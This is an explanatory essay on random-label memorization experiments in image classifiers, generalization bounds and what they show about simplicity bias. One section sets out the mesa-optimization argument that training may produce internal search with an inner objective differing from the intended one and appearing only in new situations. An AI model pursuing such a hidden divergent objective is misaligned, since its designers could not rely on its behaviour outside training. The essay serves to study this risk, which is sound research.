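# What random-label memorization shows about simplicity pressure in neural networks

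## The question and the terms it needs

Random-label memorization is the ability of a large neural network to fit training examples whose labels carry no information about them. An experimenter replaces the correct labels on a collection of photographs ("dog", "truck") with random ones, so the network can fit them only by memorizing which label goes with which photograph. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that standard image classifiers can fit random labels without error, yet the same networks, trained the same way on the correct labels, do well on photographs from outside the training set.

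The result matters because two kinds of network can get every training example right: one that stores something close to a table of answers, and one that computes them by a short general method. Anyone who wants a network to work on new cases would like to know which kind training tends to produce. The question also matters in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend. A 2019 argument holds that pressure toward simple solutions may lead training to produce networks that search internally for ways to meet an objective. If a large network always has room for a table, that pressure may not exist, or may have to come from something other than lack of room.

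### Training and test error

A neural network is a formula that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training usually starts from random parameters and proceeds by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. It then works out which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, moves all the parameters a small step in those directions, and repeats with the next batch. Training commonly goes through the whole set of examples many times.

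Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples kept out of training, and a network with low test error generalizes. Memorization means fitting the training examples in a way that doesn't help on unseen ones. Pure memorization gives zero training error and a test error equal to that of guessing, which is 90% for ten equally common classes.

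A network is overparameterized if it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit every training example. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, for instance, study a network with 75,958 parameters and at most 600 training images. Countless parameter settings then reach zero training error. Some of them generalize and some do not, and training error cannot tell them apart. (Not every important network is in this position: many large language models are not overparameterized relative to the text they train on.)

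### A table and a procedure

Addition shows how much the two kinds of solution can differ in size. There are 100 million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, and each pair has one of 19,999 possible sums. Specifying a sum takes about 14.3 bits, so a table that lists the sums in a fixed order, without storing the inputs, takes about 1.43 billion bits, or 179 megabytes. The procedure children learn at school (add the last digits, carry if necessary, move one place left) takes a few lines of code.

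The table and the procedure give identical outputs on those 100 million pairs, but they differ when part of the table is missing. Someone who has stored one million of the pairs can answer only that one percent, whereas the procedure is right for all of them and for forty-digit numbers too. A lookup-like solution is a network that stores its answers more or less example by example, and a compact algorithm is a procedure much shorter to describe than the table of answers it produces.

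The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program, in some fixed programming language, that produces it. No algorithm can compute it in general, so experimenters use upper bounds instead, such as the size of a compressed file.

By this standard the addition table is tiny, since a short program prints all 179 megabytes of it. If we replace every sum with a random label, drawn from the same range of numbers, the table itself is almost certainly close to the shortest description of its contents. This follows from a counting argument. There are about 2ⁿ possible tables of n bits, and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one table in 2ᵏ has a description that saves more than k bits. The chance of saving more than 20 bits out of 1.43 billion is therefore below one in a million.

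Real data usually fall between these extremes, with some regularity and some noise, and for them it helps to count in two parts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define the description length of a set of labels as the bits needed to write down a model p plus the bits needed to write down the labels with the model's help:

L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

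Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct label y for the input x. A label predicted with certainty takes no bits to encode, and one on which the model gives even odds between two classes takes one bit. The model has to be described only once, while the bits needed for the labels grow with the number of examples, so the best choice of model depends on how much data there is. If the addition procedure takes 1,000 bits in some code, it gives a shorter description than the plain list only after 70 sums. Marty and colleagues conclude more generally that with little data the shortest description can be a crude shortcut or a list of the few examples seen, and that more elaborate models give the shortest description only as examples accumulate. In a test with colored handwritten digits, the features their networks relied on changed with the amount of data much as this reasoning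 predicts.

### The compression argument for learned search

The argument that connects description length with AI safety comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Behavior alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. SGD is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings for ones with low loss, and they call it the base optimizer. A mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below") is a trained network that is itself an optimizer. Nobody writes down its inner objective, the one represented inside the network. Training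 selects that objective only through the outputs it leads to on the training examples. The safety worry is that it can therefore differ from the objective the programmers chose, and that the difference may appear only in new situations.

Some tasks demand a complicated policy, that is, a complicated rule from situations to actions. A policy that is enormous when written out case by case can still have a short description if a short procedure generates it. Search is one such procedure, because the network only has to store a way of finding the right move, not the right move for every position. Base optimizers generally favor simpler learned algorithms, so, all else being equal, training on these tasks can favor networks that search. In chess and Go, for example, there are a vast number of positions, but tree search guided by rules of thumb can be used in all of them.

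Hubinger and colleagues extend this point with the example of a single maze. Suppose the path through it passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each (the figures are illustrative). Writing down the turns takes 10,000 bits. A general routine for solving any maze may well take fewer, since the maze is given as input. If the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough, training on that one maze could produce a network that solves all mazes. They also note that compression offers little or no benefit for a classifier trained on random noise, as expected from the counting argument above.

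The argument depends on a preference for short descriptions, which Hubinger and colleagues treat cautiously. If a base optimizer really looked for the shortest program that performs the task, that program would plausibly be an optimizer. A tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately, can never be one. They leave unclear where realistic training falls between these two cases. SGD moves by small steps, so it reaches a search procedure only if a path of gradually improving networks leads there, and a partial search procedure may be no use at all. Search also takes time when the network runs, so a penalty on running time would favor answers worked out in advance, as in a table.

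They have another argument for learned search, which does not need a preference for simplicity. Let a task come in N variants that each require a different policy, and let the base optimizer have P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the field of candidates. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) of that budget. The rest spreads over the variants, so each one receives

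(P − f(x)) / N + x

As N grows, the fraction shrinks toward zero and only x remains, so search is worthwhile in varied environments. This is a toy model, as those who proposed it acknowledge. Experiments with random labels are relevant to the compression argument but have little bearing on this model.

### Capacity limit and inductive bias

Simplicity pressure can mean anything in training that favors simple solutions, and it could arise in two ways. The first is a capacity limit, where a network is too small to store its training answers separately. For example, ten million parameters at 32 bits each occupy 40 megabytes, so a network that size cannot hold the 179-megabyte addition table and must learn something shorter or get sums wrong. The second is an inductive bias, a tendency of the network's architecture (the layout of its units and connections) and training method to favor some solutions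 over others that fit the data equally well. This bias might lead a network to learn the procedure for addition even when it has ample room for the table.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of an argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, uses "simplicity bias" to cover explicit penalties such as weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared parameters; the implicit biases of the architecture; and the model's limited size, which pushes training to get as much performance as possible from the available capacity. The pressure from limited size weakens as networks grow. A commenter on the post objected that an agent with enough time and space turns into a lookup table, which could hold perfect play for chess, and suspected that if a network did learn something like tree search, a larger one given the same training would not. Hubinger and his colleagues added a footnote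 limiting their remark about chess to reasonable computational constraints. The objection seems to need a fuller answer if limited capacity is the only source of pressure toward simplicity. It has much less force if an inductive bias toward short descriptions persists when capacity is plentiful. Hubinger later defended that position by appeal to double descent, a pattern in which test error falls again as networks grow past the size needed to fit their data.

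Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes a similar distinction between restriction biases, which rule solutions out, and soft inductive biases, which only rank them. His running example is a polynomial with terms wⱼxʲ up to the 150th power. The fitting procedure minimizes the misfit to the data plus a penalty, the sum of γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1, so that coefficients on higher powers are penalized more. When the data points lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them all, and the penalty leads the procedure to choose the line. When the data are pure noise, the same polynomial still passes through every point. The noise experiment alone would show that the polynomial can fit arbitrary data, but not that it has a strong bias toward straight lines.

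Random labels are likewise direct evidence about a neural network's capacity but only indirect evidence about its inductive bias. A network that fits them has room to store them in a table, so lack of room cannot explain why it generalizes from an equally large set of examples with real labels, though it may still run short on a larger set. Random labels have no compact solution, so even a network with the strongest possible preference for compact algorithms would end up with a table. The contrast with real labels is better evidence about bias. In that case, a table and a general rule would both fit the data, the network has room for either, and training arrives at something that works on new pictures. Some preference must be at work, but the contrast does not identify it, and in particular does not establish that it is a preference for short descriptions.

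### Three meanings of "simple"

Researchers use "simple" for at least three properties of a function. The first is having a short description, which is the sense used in Kolmogorov complexity and the compression argument. The second is smoothness, meaning that the function's output changes little as its input changes. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measures smoothness as the average frequency of the waves that make up a function, weighted by the strength of each wave. The third is having a large parameter-space volume, the share of all parameter settings that produce the function. In this third sense, SGD might find simple functions merely because more parameter settings produce them.

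A function can have a short description and still change abruptly. One line of code can describe a square wave that jumps between 0 and 1,000 at regular intervals, but at each jump an arbitrarily small change in the input changes the output by 1,000. Conversely, a path that moves up or down by a tiny step at each point, depending on a coin toss, changes little from one point to the next but takes one bit per toss to describe.

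A function with a large volume always has a short description, but a function with a short description can have a small volume. If a function takes up a share v of the parameter settings, log₂(1/v) bits are enough to single it out once the architecture is known, so ten bits are enough for a function that fills one setting in 1,024. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reverse fails in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. One of its examples is PARITY, which reports whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. PARITY takes one line to state, but flipping any bit of any input changes the answer, so it is as far from smooth as a function can be. The paper proves that for long enough inputs, the parameter settings that compute PARITY have a volume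 of zero. The same holds for the function that copies the first bit of its input, even though flipping any other bit leaves its output unchanged. So even a short description combined with low average sensitivity does not guarantee a large volume.

Teney and colleagues found that three measures, frequency, polynomial order and compressibility, are closely correlated across ordinary networks with random parameters. This correlation is weak evidence that the measures agree on any one function, such as parity or a search routine. There is also no neutral measure to use instead. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) points out that description length is hard to quantify for neural networks, and that popular substitutes, such as the size of the parameters, can change when the same function is written with different parameters.

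The compression argument depends on which meaning of simplicity is used. A search routine is short as a program because it loops, running the same few lines for each candidate. A plain feed-forward network uses each layer's weights only once per input, so each round of the loop needs its own weights, and a short program can take many weights to express as a network. The routine's output also need not change smoothly with its input, since opening one wall in a maze can change the best path from the first turn. An experiment showing that SGD favors smooth functions therefore doesn't establish whether it favors search.

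## Image classifiers trained on random labels

Zhang and colleagues ran their random-label experiments on two standard collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, they trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. On ImageNet, they trained the full-size Inception V3.

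They corrupted the data in five ways. Two changed the labels, either by replacing each label with a random class with some probability p or by replacing all of them with random classes. The other three changed the images: shuffling the pixels of every image by the same fixed rule, shuffling the pixels of each image by a different rule, and replacing the images with random noise of matching mean and variance. They did not change the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the step size. They drew the random labels only once, so a picture of a dog labeled "airplane" kept that label on every pass through the data.

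The networks fitted all of it. These are the CIFAR-10 results with explicit regularizers (add-ons such as weight decay that are meant to prevent overfitting) switched off:

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100% | 10.12% | 82.00% |
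| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

(Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network batch by batch, which steadies training.)

The three-layer MLP has slightly more parameters than Inception and fits random labels just as well, but when both are trained on true labels, its test accuracy is 33 points lower. The two networks have about the same capacity to memorize, so the difference must come from their inductive biases.

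Random labels made training only slightly harder. The loss took longer to start falling, since at first nothing learned from one image helped with another, but then it fell quickly. Zhang and colleagues reported that random labels increased training time by a small constant factor. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, for example, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a network to sort handwritten digits into two groups. They used 20 passes through the data with true labels and needed 120 with random ones. Noise images were easier to fit than real images with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more than two photographs of frogs do, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

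When only some of the labels were wrong, the networks still reached zero training error at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily with corruption toward 90%, the error rate of random guessing. So a network can memorize the wrong labels and still learn from the correct ones.

### Exceptions and regularizers

Some networks did not fit random labels perfectly. On ImageNet, Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, though Zhang and colleagues had not tuned it for the new task and thought that tuning would probably close the gap. Its accuracy was 87.81% with weight decay, and 91.18% with both weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). On CIFAR-10, AlexNet with weight decay did not converge on random labels, although Inception and the larger MLP still fitted them perfectly with weight decay.

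Data augmentation, which shows the network a freshly cropped, flipped or rotated copy of each image on every pass, also made random labels harder to fit. Inception still fitted them to better than 99%, but only with more passes and a decay factor of 0.999 instead of 0.95. (The appendix calls this the weight decay factor, but 0.95 is given elsewhere as the decay factor for the step size, which is probably what changed.) The claim that nothing about training had to change therefore holds for the main experiments but not for every variant.

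The AlexNet failure suggests that a strong enough penalty can limit a network's capacity. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) later measured this directly and found that weight decay reduces the number of examples a network can fit.

However, regularizers do not explain why the networks generalize on true labels. Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay and 85.75% with neither. Regularizers matter more on ImageNet, where accuracy falls from 77.84% with all three to 59.80% with none. But random guessing would get only 0.1%, so most of the generalization remains without them. Augmentation alone raises accuracy to 72.95%, but unlike the other two regularizers, it adds information, such as the fact that cropping an image does not change its label.

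### Room for the table

The networks had to store little information relative to their size. A random choice among ten classes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so 50,000 random labels take about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. By the counting argument for random tables, almost no such list has a much shorter description. Inception's 1,649,402 parameters, at 32 bits each, occupy 52.8 million bits, about 318 times as much as the labels. Storing the labels therefore takes only about a tenth of a bit per parameter.

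This leaves open whether a network can put the storage to use, because it receives an image and not a position in a list, and must somehow get from the one to the other. Zhang and colleagues proved that even a very plain network can do so. For any n different inputs, each made of d numbers, and any n labels, there is a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that gives every input its label. Its units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes

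c(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·z − bⱼ, 0)

where a is a list of d weights and there are n thresholds bⱼ and n output weights wⱼ.

The proof constructs the network in three steps. The first is to choose a so that a·z is different for every training input z, which is true of almost any choice. This places the inputs along a line at positions x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. The second step is to put one threshold just before each position, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. The first input then activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and the last activates all n. The third step is to solve for the output weights. The activations form a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Every entry above the diagonal is zero and every entry on it is positive, so the matrix is triangular and invertible. For any set of labels, there are therefore output weights that produce it.

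Take three inputs at positions 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and labels 1, 0 and 1. The equations are

- 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2
- 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6
- 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10

Each new weight corrects the error that the earlier weights leave at the next input, without changing the outputs at inputs already fitted. This is about as close to a lookup table as a neural network gets, and like a lookup table, it gives no meaningful predictions away from the training points. The output is −2 at position 2.5 and 7 at position 4, although every label is 0 or 1.

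The CIFAR-10 networks took images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, so d is 2,352 and the construction needs 102,352 weights. Inception has 16 times that many. The theorem covers a different architecture, though, and establishes only that suitable weights exist. It leaves open whether SGD explores only a small, well-behaved part of what a network can represent and so never reaches such weights. The experiments show that networks of this size have enough capacity to store a lookup table for a dataset of this size, and that SGD can find one.

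### Why the standard guarantees failed

Statisticians had good reason to expect something else. The classical theory of learning gives guarantees that test error will be close to training error, and the guarantees depend on how flexible the whole class of available functions is. One measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, is almost a description of the random-label experiment. Take n inputs and give each a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Find the function in the class H that agrees with those labels best, and average over many random draws:

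R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If h also outputs +1 or −1, each term is +1 for a match and −1 for a miss, so the sum divided by n equals one minus twice the error rate. A class with only one function scores zero, since on average it matches half the labels. A class with two functions, "always +1" and "always −1", scores 0.375 on four inputs and about 0.08 on a hundred, because random labels tend to split more evenly between +1 and −1 as the number of inputs grows. A class that can fit every labeling scores 1.

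A standard guarantee for two classes is then that, with high probability, test error is at most training error plus R(H) plus a term that shrinks as n grows. When R(H) is near 1, this only limits test error to about 100%, which is true of any classifier. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network to 0.7% training error on random binary labels, which corresponds to a score of about 0.99.

The VC dimension, a related but cruder measure, is the largest number of inputs for which the class can fit every possible two-way labeling. Guarantees based on it are informative only if the number of training examples is well above it. The network just mentioned has about 472,000 parameters and was trained on 55,000 images, and the best known upper bound on its VC dimension was 26 million. The true value may be lower, but a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters, so a tighter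 bound would still not make the guarantee informative.

Uniform stability fails for another reason. It is a property of the training algorithm rather than the class of functions. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example never changes the loss on any input by more than a small amount. If that held for every training set, test error would stay close to training error even on sets with random labels. On those sets, training error is zero and test error is 90%, so SGD run for many passes is not uniformly stable. This is consistent with an existing stability analysis of SGD on networks, which Zhang and colleagues note allowed only a very few passes through the data.

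These theorems are true, but large networks do not meet their conditions. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that a simple class of functions is necessary for a guarantee that holds for any data, but not for generalizing on some particular kind of data. They also explain that counting only the functions SGD reaches does not help, because if that smaller class were simple, training error on random labels would have to be high, and it is near zero.

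### Measures that tell the two cases apart

The 2017 paper concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) republished the work as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, adding a survey of later research that included tighter bounds, work on the implicit biases of training algorithms, and double descent. They judged that a full mathematical account was still some way off. They also turned the experiment into a test of other researchers' theories. A proposed measure of generalization cannot be a good one if it has the same value for a network trained on true labels as for one trained on random labels.

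Wilson replies that measures which pass this test have existed for decades, and that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. The measures he has in mind depend on the function that training arrives at and ignore how many others were available. In the simplest version, fix a code for describing functions before seeing the data. If the trained network takes K bits in that code, then with probability at least 1 − δ

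test error ≤ training error + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

On CIFAR-10, this bound separates networks trained on random labels from those trained on true labels. Given the images, a description of a network that fits the random labels also describes the labels, so K is at least about 3.32n bits. The square root is then at least √(ln 10 / 2), or 1.07, for any n, so the bound guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels. If a network trained on 50,000 true labels can be compressed to, for illustration, 10,000 bits, the square root is about 0.26, and the bound guarantees a test error of roughly 26% or less. Wilson cites a published bound from this family that guarantees at most 16.6% test error on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence, for a network with millions of parameters.

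Dziugaite and Roy had already made such a comparison with a related bound, called PAC-Bayes, which measures how far and how precisely training has to move the parameters from their random starting point. On the two-group digit task, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 16.1% for a network with one hidden layer of 600 units trained on true labels. The actual test error was about 3%, so the bound is loose. With random labels the bound was 135%, which guarantees nothing because error cannot exceed 100%.

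Wilson also argues that neural networks are not the only models that can generalize after fitting altered labels. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that predicts from similarity to the training examples, can reach zero training error on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels altered and still generalize reasonably well, though it does steadily worse as more labels are altered. Zhang and his colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on partly corrupted labels.

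Wilson seems to be right that a suitable measure exists, but how much it explains is less clear. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that bounds of this kind are tight only if functions that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen code. They argue that this is an assumption about the data, and that calling it "simplicity" does not justify it. A different code would make different functions simple. The main theorem of *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that for overparameterized models, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned function can be close to the true error for all algorithms and all sources of data. Neither point invalidates Wilson's bound, which holds for any data, but its usefulness depends on the data.

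The bound applies to any compressible network, regardless of how it was found. If SGD produces compressible networks from real data, the bound explains why they generalize but not why SGD produced them, so it also leaves open the question of simplicity pressure.

### Whether networks store real labels too

These results don't show that image classifiers store real labels in a plain table, which would not help with new images. An experiment in the original paper shows why it would also be premature to conclude that Inception has found a compact algorithm.

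Zhang and colleagues also fitted the data with kernel methods, which are much simpler than neural networks. A kernel method keeps the training images, gives each one a coefficient, and classifies a new image by adding up the coefficients, weighted by how similar each stored image is to the new one. Fitting every training label exactly requires solving one system of linear equations. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the table of similarities took 30 gigabytes, and the test error without regularization was 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 46% using raw pixels, slightly better than the MLPs, and 17% after passing the images through 32,000 random filters. The resulting 83% accuracy is close to Inception's. So a lookup-like solution can generalize well if it uses a good measure of similarity, and test accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a compact algorithm.

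The same experiment suggested that SGD is biased toward small weights. In a linear model, each SGD step adds a multiple of one training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of training inputs. Only one such combination fits all the labels, and it is the solution with the smallest weights, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. SGD therefore favors small weights even without an explicit penalty on large ones. But small weights are a poor guide to generalization. Preprocessing the digits with a wavelet filter halved the test error, to 0.6%, while the size of the weights, by the same measure, rose from about 220 to 390.

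Measuring how many examples networks can fit gives better evidence that they treat real labels differently. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger sets of examples, starting from scratch each time, until the networks could no longer fit every example. Most of these experiments used 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. Networks fitted far fewer images with random labels than with real ones. Convolutional networks, unlike the MLPs, could fit more real-labeled images than they had parameters. They could not have stored that many labels the way they store random ones, so they must be using regularities that many images share. Networks with a larger relative gain from real labels also had a smaller gap between training and test performance (a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for MLPs).

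They also merged the 100 classes of a related dataset, CIFAR-100, into fewer classes, and random labels became harder to fit, even though a label with fewer options holds less information. This suggests that storage capacity in bits is not what limits the network. Their explanation is that with few classes, random labeling forces many dissimilar images to share a label, which goes against the network's bias.

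This argument works only near the limit, and Inception on CIFAR-10 is far from it. Some evidence suggests that networks fit real and random labels differently even when they have spare capacity. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the comparison and examined the weight matrices. With true labels the inner layers had low rank, meaning they combined their inputs in only a few independent ways. With random labels the rank was much higher. A low-rank matrix takes fewer numbers to write down, so this result hints at compression even where capacity limits did not require it.

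## What a network learns when labels are noise

A network that fits random labels has stored them somehow, but not necessarily as a table with one entry per image. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) defined memorization as the behavior of networks trained on noise, then examined whether networks trained on real images behave the same way.

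### Patterns first, noise later

Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones and tracked accuracy throughout training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. The network first learned what the correctly labeled images had in common, then memorized the exceptions.

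Other measurements in the paper support the same conclusion. If a network stored examples one by one, no example should be much easier than another. Arpit and colleagues trained an MLP 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass through the data, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real digits, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With images of pure noise, the counts varied about as much as they would by chance. With real images and random labels, the counts varied more than chance would predict, which suggests that the network made some use of shared patterns even when the labels were random.

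They also calculated how much the loss at a later step would change if the pixels of an earlier training example were slightly different. On real digits, a few examples had a large effect and most had little. On noise, nearly every example had a large effect. (This was a tiny network, with two layers of 16 units and 1,000 shrunken digits.)

"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" measures complexity by the critical sample ratio. This is the share of held-out images for which changing each pixel by at most a small amount r can change the network's answer. The paper sets r to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, far too small a change for a person to notice. The ratio was higher for networks trained on noise, and it rose steeply when a network moved from learning the correct labels to learning the wrong ones. The ratio measures complexity in terms of smoothness, so it doesn't show how many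 bits it would take to describe the network.

Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks fit real data by using patterns rather than brute-force memorization. That seems right if brute force means storing each example independently, but the evidence may not exclude lookup by similarity. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives a new image the label of the most similar stored one. Some images would be easier than others for this classifier too, because they are similar to many images of their own class.

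### Why the noise comes later

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, explain the order by looking at how gradient descent averages over examples. Take the weight that connects unit β in the next-to-last layer to the output for class α. At the start of training, when the network gives every class about the same probability, each step changes this weight roughly in proportion to

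average over x of P(α | x) · (φ(x) − φ̄)

Here P(α | x) is 1 if the training label of x is α and 0 otherwise, φ(x) is the activation of unit β on x, and φ̄ is its average over all examples. If the images labeled "frog" really are frogs, many of them shift the unit's activation in the same direction and the terms add up, whereas with random labels the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the average of 500 unrelated deviations is typically less than 5% of the size of a single one.

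Stephenson and colleagues permuted half the training labels. Before the network learned the wrong labels, it assigned many of the mislabeled images to their true class, even though training on those images had only pushed it toward the wrong one.

The same cancellation probably explains the slow start that Zhang and colleagues observed with random labels. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, call this slow start a hunting stage. It ends once the network has learned to map unrelated images with the same label to similar internal features, so that their gradients reinforce one another.

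This mechanism is an inductive bias, since it works even when the network has plenty of capacity for a lookup table. But it favors features that many examples share and that the network can already detect near its random initialization. It would not favor a short algorithm whose parts are useless until all of them are in place.

Because networks learn the noise later, regularization can selectively limit how much of it they learn. Arpit and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels, using different strengths of dropout, added noise, weight decay and adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network). Dropout worked best, especially combined with adversarial training. It could greatly reduce a network's fit to random labels while leaving accuracy on real held-out images about the same. A regularizer can therefore slow memorization, even though networks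 generalize well without one.

### What the early layers learn

Images have structure even when their labels are random. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. In many settings, these networks learned the second set faster than networks trained from scratch, whether its labels were real or random. Training tends to enlarge weights, which can itself speed up later training, but the pretrained networks kept their advantage when their weights were scaled back to their original size before the second round.

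"What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?" traces much of what a network learns from random labels to the principal components of the data, which are the independent directions in which small patches of the images vary most. The paper proves that if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the first-layer weights end up with principal components that match those of the data. The proof relies on symmetry. Neither the random starting weights nor the random labels favor any direction, so only the inputs can make one direction different from another.

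To check that this explains the head start, the researchers replaced the trained filters of a small network with new ones drawn at random with the same covariance (pattern of variation). That recovered almost all of the gain. They also calculated suitable weights directly from the images, without training on random labels. Doing this for three convolutional layers raised test accuracy after 100 steps of ordinary training from 31% to 40%. After 1,000 steps, the advantage had shrunk to three points (56% against 53%). So the early layers had learned a statistical summary of the images, which is useful for many tasks but contains no information about which label goes with which image.

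In some settings, however, pretraining slowed learning on the second task. Maennel and colleagues found that many units in the later layers had become so specialized that they stopped responding to new images. Making the network wider reduced the problem.

Stephenson and colleagues found that wrong labels also do their damage in the network's later layers. They trained a network on partly random labels for 1,000 passes through the data, then reset only its last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training. This restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its peak before the network memorized the noise.

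### When augmentation leaves no room for a table

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, made the division between layers much sharper by adding data augmentation. They trained an encoder, which turns images into features, followed by a small projector, which turns the features into labels. To test the encoder, they classified each test image by a vote of the 20 training images with the most similar features, using the true labels for this step only. These are the results for a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10:

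| Training of the network | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 40.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels | 83.6% |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% |

Training on random labels without augmentation made the features worse than those of an untrained network. With augmentation, the network still fitted every random label, yet its features were nearly as good as those from ordinary training on true labels. The projector fitted the noise, while the encoder's features hardly reflected the random labels. Training took far longer, and neither the loss nor the features improved for the first 3,000 passes.

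Anagnostidis and colleagues tested whether augmentation helps simply because it shows the network several images with the same true class. For each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the altered copies with 50 different photographs of the same true class, all sharing one random label. The vote scored 12.4%, against 54.7% for 1,000 photographs with ordinary augmentation.

The proposed explanation is a capacity limit. A ResNet18 can memorize 50,000 images, but augmentation produces a practically endless supply of altered copies. When every copy had its own random label, the network could no longer fit the data within 980,000 training steps as the number of copies grew. If all copies of a photograph share a label, the network can learn to recognize the photograph regardless of cropping or color and store one label for it, which takes less capacity. Consistent with this, the distance between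 two copies of one image, relative to the distance between different images, fell from 0.87 before training to 0.68 after. It was 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation.

This is good evidence that a shortage of capacity can force a network to compress, although the limit includes training time, so a longer run might have fitted more. The network compressed the set of altered images, but it still needed something like a lookup table for the labels. Maennel and colleagues left augmentation out of their experiments because it adds information.

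### Individual images in a network trained on true labels

The experiments so far used random labels for the main task. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) instead trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with true labels and attached a second output, or head, to predict a random label for each image. Each random label was drawn from 100,000 possible labels, so guessing would almost never succeed. The random-label loss changed only this single-layer head.

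By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. It failed on the features of an untrained network, so the features had become more specific to individual images during training. When heads were attached at different depths, accuracy rose steadily with depth, from nearly 0% after the first layer to high values in the last layers.

A network that generalizes can also make its training images easy to tell apart. The head can store labels in its tens of millions of weights, and its success shows that the features contain the information needed to single out an image. The main classifier may not use that information, so the result doesn't mean that the network classifies its training images by looking them up in a table.

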